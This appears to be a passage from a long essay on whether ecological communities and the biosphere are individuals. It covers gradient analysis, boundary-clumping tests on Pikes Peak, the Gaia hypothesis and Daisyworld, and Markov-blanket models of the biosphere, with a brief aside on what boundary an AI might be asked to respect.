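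Because the order was chosen for its smoothness, it is only weak evidence that the woods change smoothly. It is still some evidence, because if Wisconsin's woods had come in a few distinct types, reordering them would not have produced the woods in between.

Scientific fashion also helped Gleason's hypothesis. Ecology had little prestige in the 1940s, and Clements's theory was neither very quantitative nor Darwinian. Gleason's emphasis on separate species fitted much better with population genetics, the most admired biology of the day. In 1955 Curtis wrote to Gleason that most investigators were coming to accept his hypothesis. Gradient analysis replaced the classification of communities as the preferred method in the United States, according to *Foundational biogeography* (Malanson and Peet, 2019).

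In *Vegetation* (1966), Rexford Daubenmire of Washington State University still disagreed with Whittaker and Curtis, arguing that they found gradual change because they mixed together places that differed in soil, slope and past disturbance. He had studied nearly 200 remnants of untouched dry grassland in Washington, and he picked 21 on deep, gently sloping loam along a line where yearly rainfall roughly triples from west to east. With the soil held constant, he found three fairly abrupt changes in the vegetation.

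At two of the three changes, the main difference was that a single important species appeared or disappeared. If a community edge is where many species reach their limits together, these two hardly count. But one of the two species was sagebrush, a dominant plant, and where it disappears, so do the birds that need shrubs, the lichens that grow on them, and the parasites of both. This fits Kirchhoff's reading of Clements, that a community depends on its dominant species, much better than it fits the idea that all the species depend on each other. At the third change, a group of herbs and low shrubs appeared more or less together, which is closer to what most people mean by a community edge.

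Both sides had a point about method. Sampling only typical, uniform places misses many of the transitions, and mixing samples from north-facing and south-facing slopes may blur a real edge. Shipley and Keddy (1987) complained that early gradient analysis judged the patterns by eye and didn't compare them statistically with each theory's predictions, so neither side had a good way to settle the matter.

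### A test for shared limits

Leibold and Mikkelson proposed such a test in 2002, and Presley and colleagues refined it in 2010. It starts with a table that has a row for each site and a column for each species, where 1 means the species is present at that site and 0 means it is absent. The table for an invented mountain might look like this:

| Site | Oak | Hazel | Pine | Bilberry | Sedge | Moss campion |
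|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 (highest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ecologist checks three things in order. *Coherence* means that species occupy mostly unbroken runs of sites, as they all do here. If they came and went haphazardly, they wouldn't be responding to a common gradient. *Turnover* means that species replace one another along the gradient. If the high sites only had some of the low sites' species and no new ones, there would be little turnover. If both hold, the ecologist checks *boundary clumping*, which is whether the species' ranges end in the same places.

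The usual measure of clumping is Morisita's index. To keep the example simple, count the limits in each gap between neighbouring sites, and ignore the two ends of the mountain, where the survey stops whether or not the species do. With *Q* gaps, *n<sub>k</sub>* limits in gap *k* and *N* limits in all,

$$I = Q\,\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The fraction is the chance that two limits picked at random share a gap. If limits fell at random, that chance would be about 1 in *Q*, so the index compares the real chance with the random one. A value of 1 means the limits are independent, and a value above 1 means they clump.

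The invented mountain has eight limits in six gaps. Four lie between sites 2 and 3, three between sites 5 and 6, and one between sites 6 and 7. The index is therefore 6 × (12 + 6 + 0)/56, or 1.93. The next table compares this arrangement with two other arrangements of eight limits.

| Limits in each gap, from lowest to highest | Index |
|---|---|
| 0, 4, 0, 0, 3, 1 (the mountain above) | 1.93 |
| 2, 0, 3, 1, 0, 2 | 1.07 |
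| 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0.43 |

The middle row looks a bit lumpy, but random arrangements usually do. An index well below 1, as in the last row, means the limits are more evenly spaced than chance would make them. If you dropped eight limits into six gaps at random, you would get an index of 1.93 or more about 5% of the time, so even the first row is only modest evidence of clumping. With hundreds of species, a much smaller index can be statistically significant.

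### Clements's own mountain

Clements and his wife, the botanist Edith Clements, spent most of their summers for four decades at a laboratory on Pikes Peak in Colorado, which rises about 2,500 metres above the plains. In *Revisiting Clements and Gleason*, Resasco, Vázquez and colleagues (2024) applied the modern test there. They took their species from the couple's 1914 book on Rocky Mountain flowers and narrowed the selection using local plant lists. Then they downloaded records of where people had found each plant and treated the lowest and highest as its limits.

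They divided the mountain into imaginary slices rather than surveying new plots, and counted a species as present in every slice between its limits. Because the spacing of the slices might affect the answer, they tried ten spacings, from 50 to 500 metres.

The limits clumped significantly but weakly at every spacing from 100 to 500 metres. Resasco and colleagues give the index as below 1.3, compared with 4 in their made-up example of a strongly Clementsian mountain. They also write that it fell from 1.7 at 50 metres to 1.06 at 500 metres. These figures seem to conflict, probably because the 1.7 applies only to the 50-metre spacing, which they excluded for failing the turnover check.

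With 25 slices of 100 metres each, two limits placed at random would share a slice 4% of the time. An index of 1.3 raises this to 5.2%, and an index of 4 would raise it to 16%.

Species' limits also didn't cluster at any of the four ecotones botanists recognise on Pikes Peak, where clustering would be expected. These ecotones are at about 1,980, 2,440, 3,050 and 3,475 metres. The highest is the tree line, where a narrow band of stunted bristlecone pines separates the forest from the tundra. The result held when the team used other botanists' figures for the ecotones. Neighbouring bands of the mountain had nearly the same species, with a turnover score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

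This counts against the idea that communities are closed units with shared borders. It doesn't fully support Gleason's view either, because the index would be about 1 if species' limits were independent.

Several features of the method could have hidden real edges. A species found at 2,000 and 3,000 metres counts as present at 2,500 even if nobody has seen it there, and a single plant in a sheltered gully can stretch its species' range, though the index stayed about the same when the team trimmed the extremes of the ranges. Elevation is only a rough guide to growing conditions. The tree line is irregular, and very different vegetation can grow at the same elevation on slopes that face different ways, an objection Daubenmire had raised earlier.

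The biggest problem for a test of Clements is that every species counts equally, a rare herb as much as the spruce that shades a whole hillside. Hundreds of minor species could therefore hide a pattern set by a few dominant ones. The weak clumping could also be a result of where botanists collect. If they collect mostly near roads and popular trails, many species will appear to stop at the same heights.

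The tree line is a real edge for trees and for anything that can't live without them, but most plants' ranges don't end there. A conservation rule that treated everything below it as one community would split the ranges of many species.

### Bats, shores and reefs

Ecologists have run the clumping test on many other organisms and found both clumped and independent limits. Resasco and colleagues repeat a warning by Leibold and Chase that a statistically significant "Clementsian" result may reflect a much looser pattern than Clements had in mind. The result can also depend on which gradient the ecologist uses. Presley, Higgins and colleagues (2009), in *Elements of metacommunity structure of Paraguayan bats*, argue that where several gradients are at work, ecologists have to order the sites in several ways, because one ordering may miss a pattern that another shows.

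Some places do have identifiable edges. In *Properties of ecotones*, Walker, Wilson and colleagues developed a method for finding ecotones from vegetation data, without relying on an observer's judgement of where they should be, and located five along a coastal gradient. This makes it hard to argue that botanists only imagine ecotones.

The coast of the Huon Peninsula in Papua New Guinea has been rising for a long time, leaving old coral reefs in steps above the sea. In a well-known 1996 test, the palaeontologist John Pandolfi compared the corals in nine of these reefs, which grew between about 125,000 and 30,000 years ago. Reefs of different ages had similar mixtures of corals, and the mixtures differed more from place to place along the coast than from one age to another. They should have varied more if corals assembled purely by chance. But the result doesn't show where a reef community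 ends, or that the corals needed each other, because each species may have kept returning separately to conditions that suited it.

### Communities with no modern counterpart

Forests have been less constant. Trees shed pollen that sinks into lake mud and lasts for thousands of years, so researchers can work out roughly what grew near a lake at different times. Around 14,000 to 12,000 years ago, spruce grew with ash and hornbeam in parts of the American Midwest, in proportions found nowhere today. Ecologists call such combinations no-analogue communities.

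When the climate changed, species moved at different speeds and in different directions, partly because they differ in how far their seeds travel and where they can establish themselves. This is strong evidence against the view that a community has a fixed membership, as a body has fixed organs. If today's northern forest had a fixed membership, its species should have moved together. Clements could reply that each climate has its own climax and that these woods grew in a climate that no longer exists. That reply would preserve the link between climate and vegetation, but it would make communities much less permanent than his comparison with species suggests.

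The same evidence doesn't show that the species had no effect on each other. In 2009 Jacquelyn Gill and colleagues studied mud from a lake in Indiana and found that a fungus living on the dung of large plant-eaters had declined shortly before the unusual woods appeared. They suggested that ash and similar trees spread partly because mammoths, mastodons and other big animals were no longer eating them. If so, the new community formed partly because an interaction between species was lost.

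### Strong interactions without an edge

All of this evidence concerns where species live, but many plants can stop at the same line without affecting each other. Serpentine rock, for instance, makes soils so poor in nutrients and so rich in certain metals that many plants can't grow on them. Where serpentine meets ordinary rock, dozens of species may reach their limits within a few metres because each separately fails to grow on serpentine soil.

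Conversely, a woodland herb that needs shade but no particular tree can grow under oak at the bottom of a slope and under spruce at the top, so its limits match neither tree's. Whittaker inferred from his scattered peaks that the physical environment mattered far more than other species did. Wilson and colleagues object that trees alter the light, moisture and soil around them, so they must affect other species whether or not the curves line up.

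Huneman and Millstein's test for individuals concerns interactions, so the lack of shared limits doesn't refute it, but very large groups may then count as individuals. Suppose five plants grow at overlapping heights on a slope, and each interacts strongly with the ones just above and below it. The test puts all five in one cluster, even though the lowest and the highest never grow together. Clearing the middle of the slope could eventually affect plants at both ends, but there would be no natural point where one community ended and another began.

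## Does the biosphere regulate itself?

If strong interactions can link the top of a slope to the bottom, they can also link plants and animals on opposite sides of the world, which share the same air. The largest candidate for an ecological individual is the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth and the air, water and soil that it affects. Unlike a forest, the biosphere has a fairly clear edge, since very little matter arrives from space or escapes into it. People dispute whether it also keeps its own conditions steady, as a warm-blooded animal does.

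### The Gaia hypothesis

The British chemist James Lovelock came to this question through the search for life on Mars. He thought a planet's air would show whether anything lived there. He and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (1974), they proposed that all living organisms together "can act as a single entity" to regulate the planet's chemistry, acidity and possibly climate.

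Part of their evidence was that Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane. These gases react with each other, so the methane would soon disappear if microbes didn't keep making more. The air of Mars and Venus is much closer to what chemistry alone would produce.

Lovelock and Margulis also estimated that the sun had brightened by at least 30% since life began. They calculated that with air like today's, the early Earth would have had an average temperature of −5 or −16 °C, depending on how dim the sun was. Yet rocks show signs of liquid water throughout that time. They inferred that life had detected harmful trends and counteracted them. They even thought it reasonable to ask what methane is for, as a doctor might ask what a clotting protein in the blood is for.

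The idea that the biosphere regulates itself combines three increasingly strong claims, that life affects the climate, that life stabilises it, and that life does so because it evolved to. A large lake keeps the land around it from getting very hot or very cold, but nobody thinks lakes evolved to do this. Evidence that life affects or even stabilises the climate therefore doesn't settle whether life evolved to stabilise it.

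### A planet of daisies

Early critics objected that organisms could regulate a climate only if they could plan ahead. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, replied with Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. They warned that it was not a model of the Earth.

Temperature is all that matters to these daisies. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C. Their growth rate β at a local temperature *T* is

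$$\beta = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T)^2$$

Daisies spread only onto bare ground, and they die at a constant rate of 0.3. If one kind covers a share α of the planet and a share *x* is bare, then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \alpha\,(x\beta - 0.3)$$

The colours matter because of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. It is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies. A patch with albedo *a*, on a planet whose average albedo is *A*, has a local temperature of

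$$T_{\text{local}} = T_{\text{planet}} + 20\,(A - a)$$

Black patches are therefore always 10 °C (20 × 0.5) warmer than white ones. The planet's average temperature is the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs from sunlight.

When both kinds have settled at a steady level, *x*β must equal 0.3 for each, so both grow at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical and their temperatures differ by 10 °C, so the black daisies must be 5 °C above the optimum, at 27.5 °C, and the white ones 5 °C below it, at 17.5 °C. Their growth rate is then 0.918, which leaves 0.3/0.918, or 33%, of the ground bare. None of these figures depends on how bright the sun is.

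A brighter sun changes only the mix of colours. Solving the equations at three levels of brightness gives the following.

| Sun's brightness | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

As the sun brightens, the bare planet warms by 30 °C, while the planet with daisies cools by 4.5 °C. Black patches stay at 27.5 °C, bare ground at 22.5 °C and white patches at 17.5 °C, so the average falls as white daisies replace black ones.

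The regulation has limits. In *Daisyworld* (2008), a review of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues report that both kinds of daisy survive only while the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38. Above that range, white daisies can survive alone for a while. When they die, the temperature jumps, which would be hard to predict from earlier temperatures alone. The sun then has to dim well below the brightness at which they died before they can return.

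Each kind of daisy grows where the temperature suits it and competes for space, and this is enough to regulate the planet's temperature. So life could, in principle, stabilise a climate without planning to or having evolved to do so.

But the model depends on some convenient assumptions. A black daisy benefits from warming its own patch, which also warms the whole planet. Wood and colleagues call this match between local and global effects a special case that is not particularly common in the real world. An alga that releases a gas usually changes the air for every other alga as much as for itself.

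The daisies also share one fixed optimum temperature. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) describes what could happen if white daisies preferred colder conditions than black ones. They would cool the planet, grow better because of it, and cool it further. But when Lenton and Lovelock (2001) let the daisies' colours mutate, natural selection widened the range over which the planet regulated its temperature.

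Watson and Lovelock had tried reversing one of the feedbacks themselves. They put white clouds over the black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature fairly steady. Watson and Lovelock concluded that regulation depends on the peak in the growth curve, because daisies that push the temperature too far from their optimum grow more slowly and so push it less. This limit is real, but Boyle points out that if such limits explained everything, life could never drive itself extinct, and there is no good reason to think it couldn't.

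### One biosphere and no offspring

Biologists usually explain an animal's steady temperature by natural selection. Animals that controlled their temperature better left more offspring, which inherited the ability. The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that the biosphere can't have acquired anything this way, because there is only one biosphere, with no rivals to compete against and no offspring to inherit its traits.

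Selection among individual organisms can work against a trait that helps regulate the planet. Suppose half the microbes in a sea make a gas that keeps the planet warm, and making it slows their growth by 1% per generation. The warmth benefits all the microbes equally, so it doesn't offset the gas-makers' slower growth. After 500 generations, the ratio of gas-makers to other microbes has fallen from 1 to 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.007, and fewer than one in a hundred microbes make the gas.

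In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) replies that the hypothesis never required organisms to make such sacrifices. Plants release oxygen as waste from photosynthesis, so a plant that "cheated" by releasing none would gain nothing. Most defenders now agree that Gaia must work mainly through by-products like this.

This removes the problem of cheats, but waste can do harm as easily as good, and Boyle sees no clear reason why the waste of living things should tend to keep a planet habitable. Cahen likewise treated a forest's recovery after fire as a by-product, and a by-product's usefulness doesn't explain why it exists.

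### The 2025 exchange

In August 2025, *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* published papers from a meeting that brought the two sides together. By then Doolittle had changed his mind. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he argued that natural selection doesn't always need reproduction, because it can also act on differences in how long things last.

For example, suppose a hundred planets have life. On fifty of them, life happens to have a stabilising trait that keeps its chance of dying out to 10% every billion years. On the other fifty, life lacks the trait and the chance is 50%. After four billion years, about 33 of the first fifty still have life, but only about 3 of the others do. The share of living planets with the trait has risen from half to more than nine in ten, although no planet reproduced.

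Doolittle applied this to the living part of Gaia, which is all the descendants of LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. LUCA was already a complicated cell, so it probably had competitors whose descendants all died out. He thought LUCA's line may have lasted because of features of the whole line, such as its variety and its members' ability to eat each other and exchange genes.

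Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, agreed that selection for persistence can be real selection, and that a by-product can acquire a function if selection then preserves it. But they argued that selection needs a population. LUCA's competitors probably disappeared before most of the features that Gaia is supposed to explain had appeared, and since then life on Earth has been a single lineage with no competitors. Selection among planets would explain why stable biospheres are common among the survivors, but not how ours became stable.

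Another idea, sequential selection, needs only one biosphere. It goes back to a machine that the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Whenever one of its variables strayed too far, the machine rewired itself at random until it found a stable arrangement. Similarly, life might repeatedly disrupt the climate, collapse and regrow in a different form, until one form lasted. Lenton adds that each collapse leaves survivors, so the next round begins with more kinds of organism than the earliest rounds did. In several computer models, this makes later collapses rarer.

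Hermida and Okasha use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain why this isn't Darwinian. Suppose every child in a class is good at music. This could be because they all had lessons, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. Lessons explain how each child changed, whereas the exam explains why the class contains these children and not others. Natural selection works like the exam. A biosphere that goes through a series of collapses is more like a child having lessons, because one thing changes and nothing is selected over anything else.

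They don't consider sequential selection worthless for that reason. Boyle's more practical worry is that any collapse could end all life. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of life surviving ten of them is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Lenton answers that the risk falls as life becomes more diverse, but Boyle doubts that diversity reliably brings stability.

Selection among parts of the biosphere looks more promising, because there are many parts. Lenton describes a model in which simulated microbes live in connected flasks. Communities that happen to improve conditions in their own flask become denser, so they spread as more of their members spill into neighbouring flasks. Regulation of the whole system tends to emerge, and it works best with moderate mixing, because too much would make all the flasks alike.

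Doolittle doubted that communities could evolve by ordinary reproduction, because their members come from so many places that a community has "too many parents" to resemble any of them. Lenton replies that people should measure the resemblance rather than assume it is too weak, and that it was strong enough in the flasks. It is still unclear whether it is strong enough in real oceans and soils, and Lenton accepts that the models don't prove it is.

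The parts can also be cycles rather than communities. Nitrogen passes from the air into living things and back through a series of chemical steps. Different microbes can perform the same step, as different singers can perform the same song. Doolittle thinks selection may favour cycles that keep drawing in microbes to perform them. Boyle builds on this idea and proposes that rival versions of a cycle compete through their effects on the climate. But he concedes that the winning version makes conditions good for its own microbes, not necessarily for life in general.

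The two sides are closer on the central point than they seem. Lenton agrees that a single Gaia can't evolve by natural selection among biospheres, and Hermida and Okasha agree that life has helped keep the Earth habitable. They still disagree mainly about whether that help was a lucky by-product or something life tends to produce.

### What the rocks record

The main evidence for stabilisation is that the Earth has stayed habitable for about four billion years while the sun has brightened. Lenton adds that life now recycles nutrients intensively, that background extinction rates have fallen, and that swings in the carbon cycle have become smaller over the last 600 million years or so. When plants spread over the land, they roughly doubled the planet's biological productivity, raised oxygen levels and cooled the climate.

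Nonliving processes can also regulate a planet's temperature. Rain dissolves rock faster in warmer, wetter conditions, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the planet. Plants and soil microbes speed this up, but it would happen to some extent without any organisms. Hermida and Okasha also point out that any planet warmed by a star will settle into some steady state, so steadiness alone needs no special explanation.

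Life has also disrupted the climate badly. Between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesis built up in the air during the Great Oxidation. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* that this probably reduced methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and may have helped glaciers form at low latitudes. Severe "snowball Earth" glaciations also occurred between about 720 and 635 million years ago, although researchers don't know whether life triggered them. These episodes count against Lovelock and Margulis's original claim that the oceans had never frozen. The rise of land plants may also have contributed to two of the five largest mass extinctions of the past half-billion years.

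The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell, in Boyle's summary of his case against Gaia, thinks that evolutionary innovations have harmed life's prospects at least as often as they have helped, and that luck played a large part in life's survival. He also argues that a slightly warmer Earth would probably support more life, which would be strange if life regulated the temperature for its own benefit. Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, grants that Gaia has been a fruitful source of ideas but finds that the data refute many important ones. Defenders answer that regulation can be imperfect, just as a patient with a fever still has temperature control. That is fair, but they need to say in advance how much failure would count against Gaia, because otherwise they could explain away any glaciation.

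We can't tell whether life stabilises the climate just from the fact that the Earth stayed habitable long enough for us to evolve. Imagine a thousand planets on which life does nothing to steady the climate, and suppose that one of them stays habitable for four billion years by luck. If observers take that long to evolve, they will all live on that planet and find an unbroken record of life behind them. Observers in a universe where life reliably stabilises planets would find the same thing.

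Lenton accepts this and looks for a trend that luck alone wouldn't produce. If life tends towards stability, the upheavals it causes should become rarer over time. He finds the record broadly consistent with this, since new kinds of metabolism appeared quickly at first and then more slowly. But Donoghue and colleagues report that several features of the history of metabolism fit more than one model. It is also hard to know whether life or a volcano caused a collapse two billion years ago.

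Other planets would be a better test. Stars like the sun brighten with age, so a planet's surface should eventually become too hot for life. If life helps keep planets cool, astronomers should find living planets unusually often near the hot edge of the zone where water can stay liquid, and perhaps even closer to the star.

### An individual with everything inside it

Life certainly affects the climate. It has plausibly helped to stabilise the climate over very long periods, with some serious failures, but the evidence doesn't establish that it generally tends to. The claim that the biosphere evolved to regulate itself doesn't hold in its original form, because there was never a suitable population of biospheres for natural selection to act on. Selection may still have shaped some of the cycles within the biosphere.

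The biosphere could be an individual even if it regulated nothing. Huneman and Millstein's test requires only that interactions be much stronger inside than across the edge, and the biosphere easily meets this test. Lenton notes that even the exchange of material with the Earth's interior, through volcanoes for example, is small compared with what living things recycle. Lovelock and Margulis placed the biosphere's outer boundary at the top of the atmosphere, beyond which it only loses heat to space. The ozone layer makes part of that boundary a little like a membrane. It forms from oxygen produced by plants and algae, filters out much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and would fade if they stopped replacing the oxygen.

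This doesn't make the biosphere an organism. Margulis herself pointed out that no organism eats its own waste, which is more or less what the biosphere does. It doesn't give the biosphere interests either. If its stability is a by-product, then by Cahen's standard nothing is good or bad for the biosphere itself, as opposed to the creatures in it. Someone who bases interests on present self-maintenance has a better case that the biosphere has them, but still has to answer the thermostat objection.

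The top of the atmosphere would be nearly useless as a boundary for an AI to respect, because an AI could fell every forest and drain every river without crossing it. Telling the AI to keep the biosphere going would rule out more, but perhaps not much more. Lovelock and Margulis described the oxygen of the Great Oxidation as a catastrophic pollutant that must have destroyed a vast range of species and driven others into airless mud. The biosphere survived and later became far more productive.

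## Can statistics find the boundary of an ecosystem or the biosphere?

Lovelock and Margulis put the biosphere's boundary at the top of the atmosphere. A Markov blanket can be a set of measurements rather than an edge in space, so it might give the biosphere a more useful boundary. Some researchers think carbon dioxide and temperature form such a boundary. Their critics think this kind of statistics mostly returns what the analyst put in.

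### Behaving as if it predicts

According to Friston's free energy principle, anything that persists and has a Markov blanket behaves as if it predicts its surroundings and acts to make the predictions come true. Researchers call this active inference. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) lists three conditions that must hold first. The system's long-run statistics must be steady. Inside and outside must be independent given the blanket's state. Each state of the blanket also has a typical inside state and a typical outside state, and a smooth rule must link the two.

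Suppose, for example, that a house's heating averages 3, 2 and 1 kilowatts when its outer wall is at 5, 10 and 15 °C, and that the air outside averages 0, 8 and 16 °C at those same wall temperatures. The average outside temperature is then 24 minus 8 times the average heating power, so someone in the boiler room could estimate the temperature outside from the boiler alone. In active inference, the boiler is said to "encode a belief" about the weather, even if nothing in the house thinks about the weather.

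### A blanket for the biosphere

*Future climates* (2020) applied the principle to the Gaia hypothesis. It put the metabolism of living things on the inside and sunlight at the Earth's surface on the outside. The greenhouse effect and the planet's reflectivity formed the active part of the boundary, and ocean-driven temperature changes formed the sensory part.

Rubin, Heins and colleagues, including Friston, turned this into a working model in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale* (2026). The model has four quantities, each with some random noise.

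| Quantity | Role | What changes it in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | inside | temperature and crowding |
| Carbon dioxide | boundary (active) | volcanoes, weathering of rock, biomass |
| Surface temperature | boundary (sensory) | absorbed sunlight, carbon dioxide, heat lost to space |
| Absorbed sunlight | outside | the sun's brightness, and ice, which depends on temperature |

Biomass and sunlight don't appear in each other's equations, so they can affect each other only through the boundary.

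The team simulated 100 runs of 200,000 years and discarded the first half of each to reduce the effects of the starting conditions. As in the house, they fitted a rule to estimate sunlight from biomass. The average correlation between the estimates and the actual values was 0.882, where 1 would be perfect. When they forced the temperature up to 47 °C and then stopped, it returned to normal in about 750 years.

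They also ran two controls, one with biomass held constant and one where it drifted at random with no links to the climate. The tracking disappeared in both, with a correlation of 0.001 in the second. But these results were to be expected, because neither a constant nor an unconnected random variable can track anything.

In a third, more informative variant, biomass still responded to temperature but no longer removed carbon dioxide, so life could not regulate the climate. The correlation was still 0.742. Rubin and colleagues don't count this as the same kind of inference, because the prediction was worse and the rule linking biomass to sunlight had changed sign. But the result suggests that much of the tracking arises because biomass and absorbed sunlight both follow temperature, just as two thermometers on the same wall give similar readings without either predicting the other.

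Biomass tracks how much sunlight the surface absorbs, which varies within a run even though the sun's brightness stays constant. In the older model that the team adapted, absorbed sunlight was calculated directly from temperature. The team gave it a short delay and its own noise because the theory requires separate variables, a step they call a "mathematical expediency".

The tracking was also weaker in a more detailed version that treated high and low latitudes separately. In the most balanced run of that version, the correlations were 0.412 and 0.148. Rubin and colleagues describe their model as exploratory and note that it omits clouds, ocean circulation and food webs.

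The bigger problem is that Rubin and colleagues took the boundary from the model's equations, not from measurements of the Earth. The modellers didn't include a direct link between biomass and absorbed sunlight. On Earth, however, dark conifers standing in snow absorb light that the snow would have reflected. If the equations included this effect, the inside would affect the outside directly, and carbon dioxide and temperature would no longer form a blanket. Daisyworld regulates its temperature entirely through a link of this kind.

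Some defenders don't offer the idea as something to test. In *Resurrecting Gaia*, Montgomery and Hipólito (2023) argue that Gaia is a perspective that people should judge by its usefulness, and that at worst it can be unpragmatic, not false. That may be a reasonable way to defend a habit of thought, but it is less help in finding the biosphere's boundary, because a claim about where that boundary is must be capable of being wrong.

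### Chemical spots that divide

Pearson, who works at Los Alamos, measured whether a Markov blanket separated inside from outside, instead of inferring it from equations. He simulated two chemicals spreading through a flat sheet, one of which consumes the other to make more of itself. At the right settings, the consuming chemical gathers into round spots that grow, compete for the other chemical, split in two and die. He thought these spots were likely to have Markov blankets if any simple system does.

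For each spot he recorded the average concentration in its core (the inside) and in a ring just beyond its edge (the outside). He used the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the edge, as the boundary. If the flux is a blanket, then among spots with the same flux, the inside should carry no information about the outside.

Across 1,000 simulated runs, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.233, and it shrank to −0.18 once Pearson allowed for flux. The variance that the two sides share is the square of the correlation, so it fell from 5.4% to 3.3%. A blanket should remove nearly all of this shared variance, but allowing for flux removed about 39% of it, and between 38% and 40% in his other data sets.

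A second test also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line. It measures dependence in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. With nothing held fixed, the inside and outside of the spot shared 0.075 nats. Holding the flux fixed raised this to 0.130 nats, while holding the concentrations at the spot's edge fixed lowered it only to 0.061.

Knowing the boundary ties the two sides more closely together because the flux across it depends on the difference between their concentrations, so it is an effect of both. Suppose the inside and the outside are each 0 or 1, decided by separate coin tosses, and the flux is the difference between them. If you don't know the flux, knowing one side doesn't help you predict the other. Half the time the flux is zero, so the two sides must be equal, and learning the inside gives you 1 bit of information about the outside. The rest of the time the flux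 already reveals both values, so learning the inside adds nothing. On average, knowing the flux raises the dependence between the two sides from 0 to 0.5 bits.

Statisticians call such a joint effect a collider. Ecologists who used flows as an ecosystem's boundary could have the same problem. The carbon dioxide passing between a lake and the air depends on its concentration in both, so it would probably behave like Pearson's flux. A stream that feeds the lake might not, because conditions upstream mostly determine its flow.

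Pearson then tried a thicker boundary. He held fixed both the flux and the average concentrations in a band around each spot (radius about 21 pixels), and measured how much information the inside still carried about the area beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for patches of equal size with no spot in them.

| Width of band | Spots (nats) | Empty patches (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| none, flux only | 0.173 | 0.217 |
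| 8 pixels | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 16 pixels | 0.032 | about 0 |
| 24 pixels | about 0 | about 0 |

(The first figure is higher than 0.130 because he measured the outside slightly differently here.)

So a band about one radius wide separates a spot from its surroundings, but a narrower band does the same for an empty patch, because the chemicals influence each other only over short distances. The only result specific to the spots is that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further than an empty patch's.

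Pearson also calculated the spots' free energy, roughly a measure of how badly the "belief" inside a spot fits what crosses its boundary. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as he had hoped. A much cruder measure, how far a spot's profile differed from the average profile, followed almost the same curve. The chemistry fully determines what the spots do, and he doesn't take the rise and fall in free energy as evidence that they infer anything.

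The experiment covers one setting of one model, and its equations have no noise, whereas Friston's theory assumes some. It also compares inside and outside only at single moments. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that a system can have a blanket over its whole history without having one at each moment. What the boundary did last week may still affect both the inside and the outside today, even if the boundary's current state no longer shows it. Pearson's result is therefore evidence against thin blankets at single moments, but has little bearing on blankets over whole histories.

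### A map or an edge

Even a Markov blanket that separates perfectly may be a feature of a model and not of the world. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a model that lets a statistician ignore the rest. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real edge, like a cell membrane, that keeps an organism distinct from its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers use the mathematical credibility of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets, and so confuse a model with the world it describes.

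Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation, in which particles in a "primordial soup" clump together. To find a blanket, he recorded which particles affected which electrochemically and ignored the mechanical forces between them. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. The blanket then consisted of whatever directly affected those eight, whatever they directly affected, and any other direct causes of those effects. Because the forces work only at short range, the particles connected to a cluster tend to surround it, so the blanket looks like a membrane around a nucleus on the screen. Bruineberg and colleagues also stress that the method can't find a blanket until somebody has chosen the inside.

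The rule about other causes has strange results. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose by sending a command from the brain to the same neurons. If the command counts as the inside, the spinal neurons belong to the blanket because they are its effect, and the hammer belongs to the blanket, and so to the patient's boundary, because it also acts on those neurons. Similarly, if a heron is the inside and it eats minnows, an angler who catches minnows is part of the heron's boundary because both affect the minnows.

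The two models of the biosphere give the charge some support. The planet's reflectivity was part of the boundary in the 2020 account, but it is in the equation for the outside in the 2026 model. A physical edge would not have moved in six years, so the difference probably reflects a modelling choice.

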